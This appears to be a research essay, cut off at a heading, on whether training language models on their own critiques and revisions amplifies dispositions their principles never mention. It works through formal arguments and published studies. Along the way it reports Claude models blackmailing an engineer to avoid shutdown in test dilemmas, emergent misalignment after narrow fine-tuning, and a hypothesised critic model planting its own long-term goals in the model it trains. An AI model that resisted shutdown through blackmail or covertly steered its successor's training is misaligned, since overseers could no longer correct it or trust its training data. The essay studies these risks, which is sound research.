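# Does training a model on its own critiques and revisions amplify dispositions its principles never mention?

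## How is a model trained on its own critiques and revisions?

Constitutional AI is a method of training a language model on answers that a model has criticised and rewritten according to a list of principles. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Constitutional AI*, a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Training an assistant to turn down harmful requests had usually taken tens of thousands of human judgments about which of two answers was better. Bai and colleagues replaced the human judgments about harmlessness with sixteen principles and a model to apply them.

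The new model therefore learns from text that a model wrote, and every model has dispositions, meaning stable tendencies in its behaviour across many prompts. It may favour certain phrases or flatter its users. Principles about harm cover few of these dispositions. Whether the training also strengthens the ones the principles leave out depends a good deal on which model writes the text and which model learns from it.

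A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine those probabilities. Pretraining sets the weights by having the network predict an enormous quantity of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, typically prompts paired with the answers developers want. A checkpoint is one saved state of the weights, so a pretrained model and the chat assistant a company makes from it are two checkpoints with a common origin. Distillation means fine-tuning one model, which researchers call the student, on the output of another, the teacher. "Learner" and "writer" are plainer names, and they don't imply that the writer is better than the learner.

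### From a bad answer to a training example

The 2022 paper used a "helpful-only" assistant as the writer. Bai and colleagues had trained it by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant is then trained to give answers that the preference model scores highly. Here, people had judged only helpfulness, so the assistant would also help with harmful requests.

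The loop begins with a red-team prompt, a message designed to draw out a harmful answer. In the paper's example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app called VeryEasyHack. The researchers add a critique request to the conversation, asking the model to identify ways in which its last answer was harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal. The model writes that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. They then add a revision request, an instruction to rewrite the answer without any such content. In its new answer, the model warns that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy, strongly advises against it and mentions possible legal trouble.

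Each principle consists of a critique request and a matching revision request. The researchers wrote 16 principles, all about harmlessness and many nearly alike, and drew one at random for every revision. A revised answer has the same format as an original one, so the model can critique and revise it again. The researchers repeated this until each prompt had four revisions. The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and the later ones changed less. The model sometimes wrote a critique where a revision belonged, so the researchers added worked examples of both to its prompt.

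They then discarded the bad answer and the critiques. What remains is the user's request followed by a revision, as though the assistant had answered that way at once. For a request $x$ and a revision made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, standard fine-tuning adjusts the learner's weights to lower

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

which is large when the learner finds the revision improbable. The sum makes no distinction between words that the principle called for and words that the writer would have used anyway. Token for token, a stock opening phrase counts as much as the refusal that follows it.

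Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of the red-team prompts, and a pretrained model generated another 140,335, for a total of 182,831. Four revisions each comes to about 731,000 revised answers. To keep the learner helpful, the researchers also took 135,296 ordinary prompts, had the helpful assistant answer each one twice, and mixed these answers in. This part of the recipe is easy to overlook. It adds roughly 271,000 examples, 27% of the total, which went through no critique and no revision. They are plain distillation of the writer's everyday manner. (The 27% assumes that revisions from every step went into fine-tuning, as the method section specifies. In their introduction Bai and colleagues mention only the final revisions, and on that count the share of unrevised answers would be about 60%.)

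All sampling ran at temperature 1, which means the model draws each token with exactly the probability it assigns. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens more heavily. So if the model generating the data opens one in twenty ordinary answers with the same compliment, about one in twenty of the unrevised examples will too. Training made one pass through the data.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting model more harmless than the helpful assistant that had written its training data. This was the intended result, since the principles addressed harmlessness and the training was meant to move the model beyond the assistant's ordinary behaviour. The critiques themselves made little difference in the larger models. The crowdworkers compared models only on helpfulness and harmlessness, so their ratings don't show whether training also amplified tics or tastes.

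### Which model does the learning?

In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, a helpful RLHF model writes the critiques and revisions, and the researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the revised responses. Bai and colleagues describe the method this way in the overview, in the method section (with "pre-trained" in italics) and again in the training details. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, summarises the pipeline the same way. The abstract and web page for *Constitutional AI* instead say that the researchers "finetune the original model on revised responses", which suggests that the model teaches itself, but the detailed account in the body of the paper is more reliable.

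The writer had therefore been through RLHF, and the learner had not. The RLHF models in the paper come directly from pretrained models of one series, so a writer and a learner of the same size almost certainly had the same pretrained ancestor. That makes the original recipe one of three possible arrangements:

- Same-checkpoint training: the writer and the learner start from identical weights. A model rewrites its answers, and developers then fine-tune that very model on the rewrites.
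- Shared-base training: the writer and the learner are different checkpoints descended from the same pretrained model. The 2022 recipe belongs here.
- An outside writer: the learner descends from a different pretrained model, as when a small open model learns from the answers of a large commercial one.

How to interpret a before-and-after comparison depends on whether the writer and the learner start from the same checkpoint. Suppose a writer praises the question in 10% of its answers and a pretrained learner does so in 1%. If the learner reaches 8% after fine-tuning, it has picked up a disposition the writer already had, which is transfer and can be explained by ordinary imitation. Amplification requires the learner to pass 10%, because only then is the disposition stronger than it was in the model that wrote the data. A researcher using the 2022 arrangement who compared the learner only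 with its earlier self could easily mistake the rise from 1% to 8% for amplification. In same-checkpoint training, both models start at 10%, so any rise counts as amplification.

### The reinforcement stage

Bai and colleagues followed the supervised stage with reinforcement learning, which made the model much more harmless still. This stage involves no revisions. The fine-tuned model from the supervised stage gives two answers to a prompt. A separate feedback model, typically a pretrained one, receives a multiple-choice question containing both answers and a randomly drawn principle. The probabilities it assigns to options A and B become the label for that pair. The researchers combined 182,831 of these harmlessness labels with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a preference model on them, and used its scores to train the assistant further.

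In the reinforcement learning stage, the model trains on its own samples and receives only a score from any other model. The score can't teach it another model's phrasing, but it can reinforce a phrase the model already uses if the preference model rates answers containing that phrase more highly. Over-trained models in the paper did fall into stock reassurances. Reinforcement learning also starts from whatever dispositions the supervised stage left in the model.

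### What developers do now

Anthropic still uses Claude to write training data for Claude. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, a long document that explains Claude's values and replaces an earlier list of standalone principles. According to the announcement, Claude uses the constitution to construct "many kinds of synthetic training data" for future versions, including answers in line with its values and rankings of possible answers. Anthropic traces these techniques to 2023 and says its approach has "evolved significantly" since. It does not specify how closely the checkpoints that write the data are related to those trained on it.

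Anthropic described a method called character training in June 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024). Claude writes user messages relevant to a desired trait, answers them in line with that trait and ranks its own answers. A preference model then learns from the rankings. The pipeline used only text that Claude had generated, but people still chose and adjusted the traits by hand.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe a current pipeline in much more detail in *Teaching Claude Why*. To stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown, they built a set of conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical problem. Claude drafts and improves the user's request, then answers it under an added instruction that encourages responses in line with the constitution. Finally, a new instance of Claude receives the conversation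 and the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrites the answer to fit that section as closely as possible. This pipeline no longer includes a separate critique or a random draw of principles, but developers still fine-tune on answers that a model has revised to follow written principles.

Most of the benefit came from the rewriting step. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the test dilemmas before this training and in about 1% after it. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting step, the rate was 19%. They report using the techniques in the paper on every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onward, so self-rewriting is still useful in commercial training.

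Sonnet 4 also wrote this dataset. Most of the experiments in the paper further fine-tuned Sonnet 4, the smaller Haiku 4.5, or their pretrained bases. Training Sonnet 4 on its own rewrites was same-checkpoint training, and training its base on them was shared-base training. A study of how such training affects unrelated dispositions would have to separate these cases. Kutasov and colleagues had no reason to, since they were measuring misbehaviour and knowledge of the constitution.

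Outside Anthropic, *Beyond Preferences* (2026) stays close to the 2022 loop. Its critique template applies one principle to produce a rationale and a short list of required changes. The revision template then requires a better answer "using ONLY the specific critique below", and a Mistral model is trained on the requests and revised answers. This narrow instruction should preserve more of the original draft, including any tics, than a free rewrite would. The revision template also requires the answer to be short and clear, whatever the principle. Such instructions shape the training text even though they aren't in any list of principles.

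In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), most of them at Duke University, train models to draft, criticise and revise within a single response, under principles that the deployer supplies at the time of use. In the first phase, the model being trained writes only the draft, and GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model, writes the critique and the revision, so most of the text comes from another model. The second phase is reinforcement learning, in which a judge model compares the revision with the draft, and the draft with what the untrained model would have written.

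Bell and colleagues also tried using the model's own original checkpoint as the judge. On principles absent from training, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way beat its untrained self, which had the same principles in its prompt, in 89% of comparisons. With the stronger judge, the figure was 95%. Using the original checkpoint comes closer to a model supervising itself, though the first phase had already trained it on text from GPT-4.1.

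After training, the models' final answers were on average about twice as long as when the researchers only prompted the same models to critique and revise. The judge was told not to reward length, and the scoring penalised responses above 512 tokens, so training seems to have amplified a tendency nobody asked for. But the trained models also revised more often and explained their refusals more fully, and they had GPT-4.1's writing to imitate, so the result is weak evidence that training a model on its own critiques and revisions can amplify its own dispositions.

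### What counts as an unstated disposition?

A disposition is unstated if none of the principles in use mentions it, for or against. Flattery, for example, is unstated in a set of sixteen principles about harm. But Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that they do not want Claude to be obsequious, so flattery is a stated disposition for a model trained on that document. Longer, more detailed principles leave fewer dispositions unstated.

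The simplest example is a verbal tic, such as opening a large share of answers with the same compliment. Tics are convenient for experiments because they do little damage and are easy to count.

A model's preferences show in what it picks when the prompt leaves the choice open. The appendix of Kutasov and colleagues' paper gives an example. When they had Claude write documents about the constitution, their prompt told it to avoid common names, particularly Chen, Johnson, Miller, Smith, Martinez, Sarah and Emily, presumably because those names kept turning up. A rewrite aimed at good values would have no reason to remove overused names, since they have nothing to do with values. The developers had to ban them by hand, which only works for preferences that someone notices.

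A more serious effect is emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing security holes. The model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect and showed that training on bad advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance also causes it. When a user who needed money quickly asked for ten ideas, the GPT-4o trained on wrong car advice listed robbing a bank first. Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control people, or promotes illegal or unethical acts, but not if it merely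 expresses a wish for more power.

Training on correct advice in the same fields had no such effect. Safety training made little difference. A helpful-only GPT-4o, the same kind of model that did the writing in the 2022 recipe, became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

Principles about harm rule out most of what an emergently misaligned model would write, so emergent misalignment is hardly an unstated disposition under them. It would be one under principles about something else, such as clarity or brevity, and a clean experiment would need principles of that kind. The emergent misalignment experiments also differ from critique-revision training because their models learned from plainly bad answers, mostly written by a model instructed to be wrong, whereas revisions are meant to improve answers. The experiments do show that fine-tuning on narrow material can change behaviour far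 outside it.

Askell and colleagues, who develop Claude, report the same thing. They write that training Claude to show "even quite narrow behavior" often has broad effects on its understanding of who it is. For example, if Claude were trained always to recommend professional help when emotional topics come up, even when this doesn't serve the person, it might generalise to being the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. They expect parts of Claude's character to depart from their document because training methods "remain imperfect and imprecise". They also list "several Claude models" among the document's authors, so Claude has contributed to the principles as well as to the training text.

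### An early warning

Bai and colleagues partly anticipated the problem in 2022. They wrote that, beyond helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, they had left their models' behaviour to patterns of generalisation from pretraining that they did not directly control, and that correlations among those patterns might have unforeseen consequences. They saw constitutional methods as a way to study this with few resources.

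A more pointed version of this argument appears in *Model-driven feedback could amplify alignment failures*, a post on LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of AI safety. The post argues that a model's failings appear in its outputs and that fine-tuning on those outputs could make the failings worse. It groups Constitutional AI with other work from 2022 in which models supply their own training signal, including a method that fine-tunes a model on the answers it gives most consistently.

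The post draws support from older work on self-training, in which a classifier labels new data and then learns from its own labels. In 2003, Cozman and colleagues analysed when such extra data helps a statistical estimator and when it hurts. In 2020, Arazo and colleagues found that naive self-labelling can damage image classifiers and that data augmentation reduces the damage. The post also raises the possibility that a model with long-term goals could become aware of its training and use its role as critic to plant those goals in the model being trained. As a remedy, it suggests keeping people at the centre of the process, with models writing critiques that help a human judge.

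The post contains no experiments, and it concedes that experiments up to then had found more benefit than harm. It also describes Constitutional AI as training the generator to imitate its own rewritten answers. The abstract of the 2022 paper invites this same-checkpoint reading, but it is mistaken. The mistake is not very damaging, because same-checkpoint versions have since come into use.

The analogy with self-labelling is weaker. If a classifier labels a cat as a dog and then trains on that label, it learns the error because nothing changes the label before training. In critique-revision training, the model edits its response first, and the edit might remove a disposition, leave it unchanged or strengthen it.

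## When can training on its own output strengthen what a model already does?

Transfer raises a learner's level of a disposition toward the writer's level, and amplification raises it past that level. Besides fading, two other results are possible. In persistence, the learner already has the disposition and keeps it at about the same level. In spread, the learner shows the disposition in contexts where the writer did not. Researchers can tell these four results apart only by testing both models on the same prompts, with both answering directly.

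A behavior that spreads to new kinds of prompts is easy to mistake for one that has been amplified. Suppose a writer compliments the user on 10% of programming questions and never on medical ones, and the learner does so on 10% of both. Over an equal mix of questions, the rate doubles from 5% to 10%, but the rate on programming questions stays the same. Telling spread from amplification requires measuring the rate separately for each kind of prompt.

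Researchers also define amplification differently. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) compares a procedure with plain sampling from the same model and counts any rise in bad behaviour above a chosen threshold. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) scores traits from 1 to 100 over many rounds of training. It counts a run as amplification only if some model from the fourth round onward scores at least 15 points above the model that started the chain. The wide margin excludes scoring noise, but it would also exclude a trait that rose gradually from 10 points to 20.

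### Unfiltered self-training

The natural baseline is a loop with no critique and no filter. A model answers a set of prompts at temperature 1, and developers fine-tune the same checkpoint on every answer. Write $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Each training example moves the weights along $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, the direction that makes that answer likelier. Averaged over all the answers the model might have given, this direction is

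$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

A verbal tic illustrates the cancellation. Suppose a model opens 10% of its answers with a compliment, and a single number, the log-odds of doing so, controls that rate. Each training answer with a compliment pushes the number up by 0.9, because the model gave the compliment a low probability. Each answer without one pushes it down by only 0.1, but these answers are nine times as common, so the pushes cancel on average.

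The average push on the weights themselves is zero, which rules out both growth on the training prompts and spread to other prompts. The derivation strictly covers only the starting point, but later steps don't add a trend, because the model that best fits a very large sample from the original model is the original model.

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, tested this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Over five rounds, they repeatedly had the model answer the same 3,000 factual questions and then fine-tuned it on its answers. In the standard version of the loop, the model's entropy on its own answers, which measures how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens, fell by 60% over four rounds. Its accuracy on a separate test barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%.

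Sumit and colleagues' standard loop departed from the ideal by training on each answer twice and by using top-p sampling, which drops the least likely tokens at every step. Training on each answer once removed most of the sharpening, and exact sampling removed the rest. With both changes, entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 in the first round and 0.296 four rounds later. This result matches the derivation's prediction, though it comes from a single random seed. When entropy falls, common choices become more common. That is one way for a tic to grow, although falling entropy isn't itself a disposition like a tic or a taste.

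Even in the flat run, the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions fell somewhat. So a model's behaviour can change on prompts unlike the training prompts while its ordinary output stays the same.

In 2022, Bai and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and trained for one pass through the data, both neutral settings. If the supervised stage of their method amplified anything, the cause was probably something other than these settings.

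### Revisions come from a different prompt

In critique-revision training, the answers in the dataset come from $p_\theta(y \mid x, c)$, where $c$ is the draft, the critique and the instructions. The learner is trained to produce them from $x$ alone. If the compliment appears in a share $r$ of revisions and a share $p$ of direct answers, the average push on the log-odds in same-checkpoint training is $r - p$ instead of zero. The learner therefore moves toward the rate in the revisions, whether that is higher or lower than its own.

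To put figures on this, we can assume perfect imitation, meaning that after training the learner shows the disposition exactly as often as it appears in the training data. Real fine-tuning usually stops short of that because developers use small learning rates and limited data. The learner may also generalise in ways the data don't determine. The figures are therefore best read as a direction and a rough scale.

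Suppose 10 out of 100 drafts contain a compliment, and a revision removes it from 30% of those drafts and adds one to 5% of the other 90. On average, the revision deletes 3 compliments and adds 4.5, so the rate rises from 10% to 11.5%. When a disposition is rare, a slight tendency to add it can outweigh a strong tendency to remove it, because far more drafts lack it than have it. If four successive revisions follow the same rule, as they might in the 2022 recipe, the rate after the last one is about 13.5%.

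A learner that imitates those last revisions perfectly will compliment users more often than the writer did in direct answers. Imitation alone has therefore amplified the disposition, even though the learner's compliments are no more frequent than those in its training data.

In a same-checkpoint version of the 2022 recipe, the unrevised answers in the mix would hold the rate at 10% on ordinary prompts while the revisions raised it on red-team prompts. A perfect imitator would learn both rates, but a real model uses the same weights for both kinds of prompt, so some of the increase would probably spread to ordinary prompts. The arithmetic can't show how much. That spread could matter more than the increase on red-team prompts, because users mostly ask ordinary questions.

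Africa and Mani, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, call the gap between the model's own answers and the answers it trains on distributional shift. They define it as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The divergence can show that a procedure has changed the text, but it doesn't show the direction of the change. Deleting every compliment and adding a compliment to every answer would both produce a large value, so the divergence can't replace counting how often the disposition appears in drafts and revisions.

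### Selection can compound

Developers often generate several answers and keep the better ones. If a filter keeps answers with the disposition $w$ times as often as answers without it, the odds of the disposition in the surviving data are $w$ times the old odds:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = w\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If a disposition starts at a rate of 10% and $w = 1.2$, one round raises the rate to 11.8%, a change that a small evaluation would probably miss. Ten rounds multiply the odds by $1.2^{10}$, or about 6.2, which raises the rate to about 41%. This assumes perfect imitation and a filter that keeps the same bias throughout. If the learner moves only halfway toward its data in each round, the rate after ten rounds is about 22%.

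The filter can strengthen the disposition without rewarding it directly. A preference model that scores warm answers higher will favour compliments if warm answers tend to contain them. Africa and Mani give the general condition in Proposition 3.2. Their setup draws $k$ independent answers to a fixed prompt from the model, scores each, and keeps the highest-scoring one. They write $\eta(s)$ for the probability that an answer with score $s$ is misaligned. If $\eta$ never decreases as $s$ rises, the selected answer is at least as likely to be misaligned as a single draw, and this likelihood never falls as $k$ grows. If $\eta$ never increases, both conclusions reverse.

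The proof starts from the fact that the best of $k$ scores tends to be higher than a single score. Selection therefore moves probability toward higher values of $s$, and the misalignment rate of the selected answers is the average of $\eta$ over this shifted distribution. The rate strictly rises only if $\eta$ increases somewhere in the range of scores that selection affects. The same argument applies to other traits, such as giving a compliment or using a favourite name. In the extreme case where the scorer always prefers an answer with the compliment, picking the best of four raises the compliment rate from 10% to 34%.

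Proposition 3.2 has limited bearing on the supervised stage of critique-revision training. The model sees its previous answer when it writes a revision, so the revision isn't an independent draw, and Bai and colleagues did not pick the best-scoring revision. The proposition fits methods that explicitly rank answers much better, such as the character training in which Claude ranked its own answers. In Africa and Mani's own experiments, $\eta$ was mostly close to flat, so selection could not explain most of the changes they saw.

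By contrast, direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, making the chosen answer more likely than the rejected one. Developers could use the revision as the chosen answer and the draft as the rejected one, a small change to the original loop. Only pairs whose answers differ in the disposition would then affect it. The editor described earlier adds a compliment in 4.5% of pairs and removes one in 3%, a ratio of 1.5 to 1.

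In a model with just this two-way choice, the optimum of the DPO objective multiplies the odds by $1.5^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. At $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, that would raise the rate from 10% to about 87%. Practical training stops well before this optimum, and a real model also learns other things from each pair. Still, DPO rewards the model for widening the difference between revision and draft, whereas imitation training doesn't reward it for exceeding the revisions' rate of 11.5%.

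### Sampling below temperature 1

Lower temperatures sharpen a model's choices before any critic or filter sees them. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At $T = 0.5$ this means squaring. If a model picks one of two words 60% of the time, the share becomes

$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 69\%.$$

Sampling at temperature 0.5 reduces a 10% share to about 1.2%. If the model imitated these samples perfectly, fine-tuning on them would make it produce the sharper rates even at temperature 1. Repeating the process, with each new model sampled at 0.5, would raise the choice that began at 60% to about 84% after two rounds and 96% after three.

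Low temperature strengthens majority habits and suppresses rare ones, at least when there are only two options. With more options, it favours the most common token, which can belong to the rarer behaviour. Suppose a model opens with a compliment 60% of the time, split evenly among five first words at 12% each, and starts with the same plain word the other 40% of the time. At $T = 0.5$, compliments fall to 31% because the plain word is the most common single token. Low temperature would therefore favour a stock phrase over a general inclination to flatter in varied language.

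Top-p sampling has a similar effect. In the loop that Sumit and colleagues studied, the cutoff was 0.95, so whenever one token had at least that probability, the model always chose it. This happened at 73% of steps at the start and 90% after five rounds, so the sampler's sharpening effect grew as the model became sharper. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026) describes a useful form of this effect, in which fine-tuning a model on its own raw, unchecked samples, generated under altered decoding settings, changes the model itself and improves its code.

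Sampling settings can easily confound an experiment on revision. In the self-refinement method that Africa and Mani tested, the model wrote its draft by always taking the most likely token, then revised it at temperature 0.6 with a top-p cutoff of 0.9. A draft written this way would almost never contain a compliment that the model normally uses one time in ten. If the trained model compliments users less, either the revision prompt or the sampling could be the cause.

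### Chance and mismatched checkpoints

The derivation shows zero change only on average, and individual datasets vary. If a model compliments users in 10% of its answers, a sample of 1,000 answers will usually contain between 80 and 120 compliments, so a model that imitated the sample perfectly could end up anywhere from 8% to 12%. Nothing pulls the next round back toward 10%, so the errors accumulate. In this idealised process, the expected rate stays at 10%, but any single chain of training rounds eventually produces a model that never compliments users (a 90% chance) or always does (a 10% chance). Population geneticists call this process neutral drift.

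When each model in a chain is trained on the previous one's output, chance reduces variety on average, because a habit that the chain has lost cannot return through sampling. Researchers call severe narrowing of this kind model collapse. Chance does not favour any one disposition, so amplification in a particular direction is a separate phenomenon. Wang (2025) found in *Bias Amplification* that a political slant in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, kept growing over rounds of self-training even when countermeasures had reduced collapse.

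Chance can also make a model noticeably worse in one round of training. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) reports an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own answers, sampled at temperature 1. The model got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. The researchers suggest that each finite batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so the first updates change the weights, and the model is then training on text that no longer quite matches its own output. There are more ways to worsen a well-tuned skill than to improve it, so random changes can look like a directed decline. The same may be true of a planted disposition, in which case a drop in how often it appears is weak evidence that revision removed it.

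If the learner starts this training with different weights from the writer's, the average push is nonzero even on unfiltered text. In the two-way example, it equals the writer's rate minus the learner's. Under perfect imitation, the push reaches zero once the two rates match, so training only transfers the writer's disposition to the learner. If both models were originally trained from the same initial weights, this transfer can occur even through text unrelated to the disposition. The supervised stage in 2022 combined transfer with the effect of revision, so a rise in the learner's rate could come from either.

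DPO can keep amplifying a difference between two checkpoints. Roe and colleagues tried a version in which the current model supplied the chosen answers and the original model, from before the trait was planted, supplied the rejected ones. At the start of each round, the chosen answers contribute nothing on average, by the zero-gradient result, but the rejected answers push the current model away from the original. If the current model compliments users more often than the original did, training raises the rate further, which widens the gap for the next round. In their experiments, traits grew reliably in this set-up when each round continued from the previous model's weights.

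### Chains of learners

Some of the theory about repeated training comes from the study of human language. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses a chain in which each person learns a language from the previous person's utterances and then speaks to the next. Every learner starts with the same prior, a set of probabilities for the possible languages before hearing any data. Learners need little evidence to adopt a language with a high prior probability. After hearing data $d$, the learner uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each language $h$ to $P(h \mid d) \propto P(d \mid h)\,P(h)$.

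If each learner then picks a language at random according to these updated probabilities, the chain converges to the prior. The first speaker's language is a single piece of evidence whose influence fades, while every new learner applies the prior again. Griffiths and Kalish illustrate this with two languages that agree on half of all utterances, a 60% prior for one of them, and a small rate of speaking errors. With errors at 5%, their formulas show that if the first speaker uses the favoured language, the probability that a learner uses it is 76% after one generation, 66% after two, and eventually 60%. If the first speaker uses the other language, the probability of the favoured one rises to the same 60%. Repeated training of this kind therefore moves each disposition toward its prior level, strengthening it if it starts below that level and weakening it if it starts above.

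If each learner adopts the most probable language instead of picking at random, even a slight bias is enough to make one language dominant. With the same overlap and error rate, the favoured language ends up with about 95% of the speakers for any prior between 50% and 95%. Griffiths and Kalish add that gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, can count as a form of choosing the most probable option.

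*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to language models. Under its Proposition 1, if Bayesian agents share a prior and always choose the most probable hypothesis, all belief eventually settles on one hypothesis at a peak of the prior after enough generations. The paper also allows for an "interaction phase" between learning and teaching, in which feedback from a task, a person or a model rules out unsuitable hypotheses. Belief then settles on a peak among those that remain.

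Critique under written principles resembles this interaction phase, but the principles may not constrain dispositions they never mention. A principle against harm can eliminate the hypothesis "give dangerous instructions", but it rules out neither "open with a compliment" nor "do not open with a compliment", so the prior can determine which of those the model learns.

Ren and colleagues say that a model that keeps learning from its own samples will inevitably amplify its biases, provided that learning makes it more confident in those samples. Their claim depends heavily on that condition, because if the samples exactly follow the model's own distribution and it trains on them only once, the changes in its confidence cancel out on average. Their agents also start each generation from the original prior and have to infer the previous agent's hypothesis from limited data, whereas in same-checkpoint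 training the learner starts with the writer's weights and has nothing to infer.

Restarting every round from the same pretrained model is closer to what the theory assumes, because the learners then share a prior. Roe and colleagues did this with supervised fine-tuning, and most traits held steady or decayed. That fits the theory for a planted trait that the original model did not tend to show, though other explanations would fit too.

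It is also unclear what a language model's prior contains. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), which treats each round of fine-tuning as a generation, suggests that it includes biases toward frequent words, simple patterns and local coherence. Such biases would more obviously strengthen a stock phrase than ill will. Each generation in that work passes on 50,000 passages, far more than in typical experiments with people, and this larger amount of data slows the drift toward the prior but doesn't stop it.

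Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, reach a related result without Bayesian learners. They fit a smooth function to data points, replace the data with the function's own predictions, fit again, and repeat. Each fit includes a penalty on complexity, known as regularisation. The predictions split into independent components, and round $t$ multiplies component $k$ by

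$$\frac{d_k}{c_t + d_k},$$

where $d_k$ is large for patterns the penalty tolerates and $c_t$ reflects the strength of the penalty in that round. If $c_t$ stayed at 1, a component with $d_k = 9$ would keep 73% of its size after three rounds, and one with $d_k = 1$ would keep 12.5%. Simple patterns come to dominate because the others shrink faster. A few rounds can reduce overfitting, but further rounds underfit, and eventually the function collapses to zero.

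The theorem is about amplified regularisation and doesn't establish amplified dispositions, because nothing grows in absolute terms. Its setting also differs from critique-revision training. Mobahi and colleagues minimise squared error on exact predictions with an explicit penalty, whereas language models learn from sampled text, start from weights that already fit much of that text, and often have no comparable penalty. The theorem makes it plausible that repeated self-training favours simple habits over elaborate ones, but it doesn't show how quickly this would happen in a chatbot.

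Critique-revision training breaks one more assumption that these theories share. In the basic versions, each generation learns from the previous one's unedited output, and even the interaction phase of Ren and colleagues only rules hypotheses out. A revision can put something in. Take the editor that removes 30% of existing compliments and adds one to 5% of the other drafts, and let same-checkpoint training repeat with one revision per round. Under perfect imitation, the rate converges to

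$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.30} \approx 14.3\%,$$

whether the model started at 1% or at 80%. This is the formula Griffiths and Kalish give for any chain with two languages, with the editor's adding and removing in place of errors in transmission. A model that began with few compliments would amplify them, and one that began with many would lose most of them. The two editing rates would probably change as the model did, but both can be counted directly in pairs of drafts and revisions.

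## What do models put into critiques and revisions that the principles did not ask for?

Whether critique-revision training strengthens a habit depends on how often revisions add it and how often they remove it, and written principles barely address either. A principle against harm allows many answers that differ in tone, length, examples and judgement, and the model's habits largely determine which one it writes. If a disposition enters the training data this way, a person could find it by comparing drafts with revisions.

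In a constructed example, a user suspects a business partner of stealing and asks how to get into the partner's email. The draft suggests trying birthdays and pet names as passwords. The critique, written under a harmlessness principle, is that this is illegal and invades the partner's privacy. The revision opens with "It's clear how much integrity you bring to your business", then advises against breaking in and explains that a lawyer may be able to obtain the messages through a court. The principle explains everything in the revision except the compliment. The revision would have been just as harmless without it, but a model that usually softens its refusals will tend to add one. The model is then trained on the request and the revision, including the compliment.

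Real revisions can keep or drop phrases such as a cheerful opening or a closing offer to elaborate for no stated reason. In *Reflect*, a separate paper from their work on trained revision, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a version that needs only prompting. The model answers with the principles in its prompt, scores its answer from 1 to 5 on each principle, and writes a critique and a revision if any score falls below 3. In one transcript, a small Mistral model advises a parent on chores under a principle that calls for major events in US history. The revision adds the Great Depression and the Underground Railroad, and it keeps the draft's cheerful "Absolutely!" and the sentence after it word for word. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds local resources to advice on taking notes and drops the draft's closing offer to elaborate, even though its own evaluation had counted that offer in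 the draft's favour.

A few transcripts can't show how often revisions add or remove things, but the same paper does show that a model fine-tuned on revisions learns their visible content. Bell and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-Mini on 1,664 revised answers, written under principles that asked for things like poetic framing, gentle humour and non-Western historical parallels. Without the principles in its prompt, the model's average score for following them rose from 1.68 to 4.60 out of 5. DPO on similar data barely moved the score, though it used a much lower learning-rate setting. The principles asked for these traits, so the result is evidence of how readily a model learns the style of its revisions, but it doesn't measure how often revisions contain anything unrequested.

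### What rewriting adds

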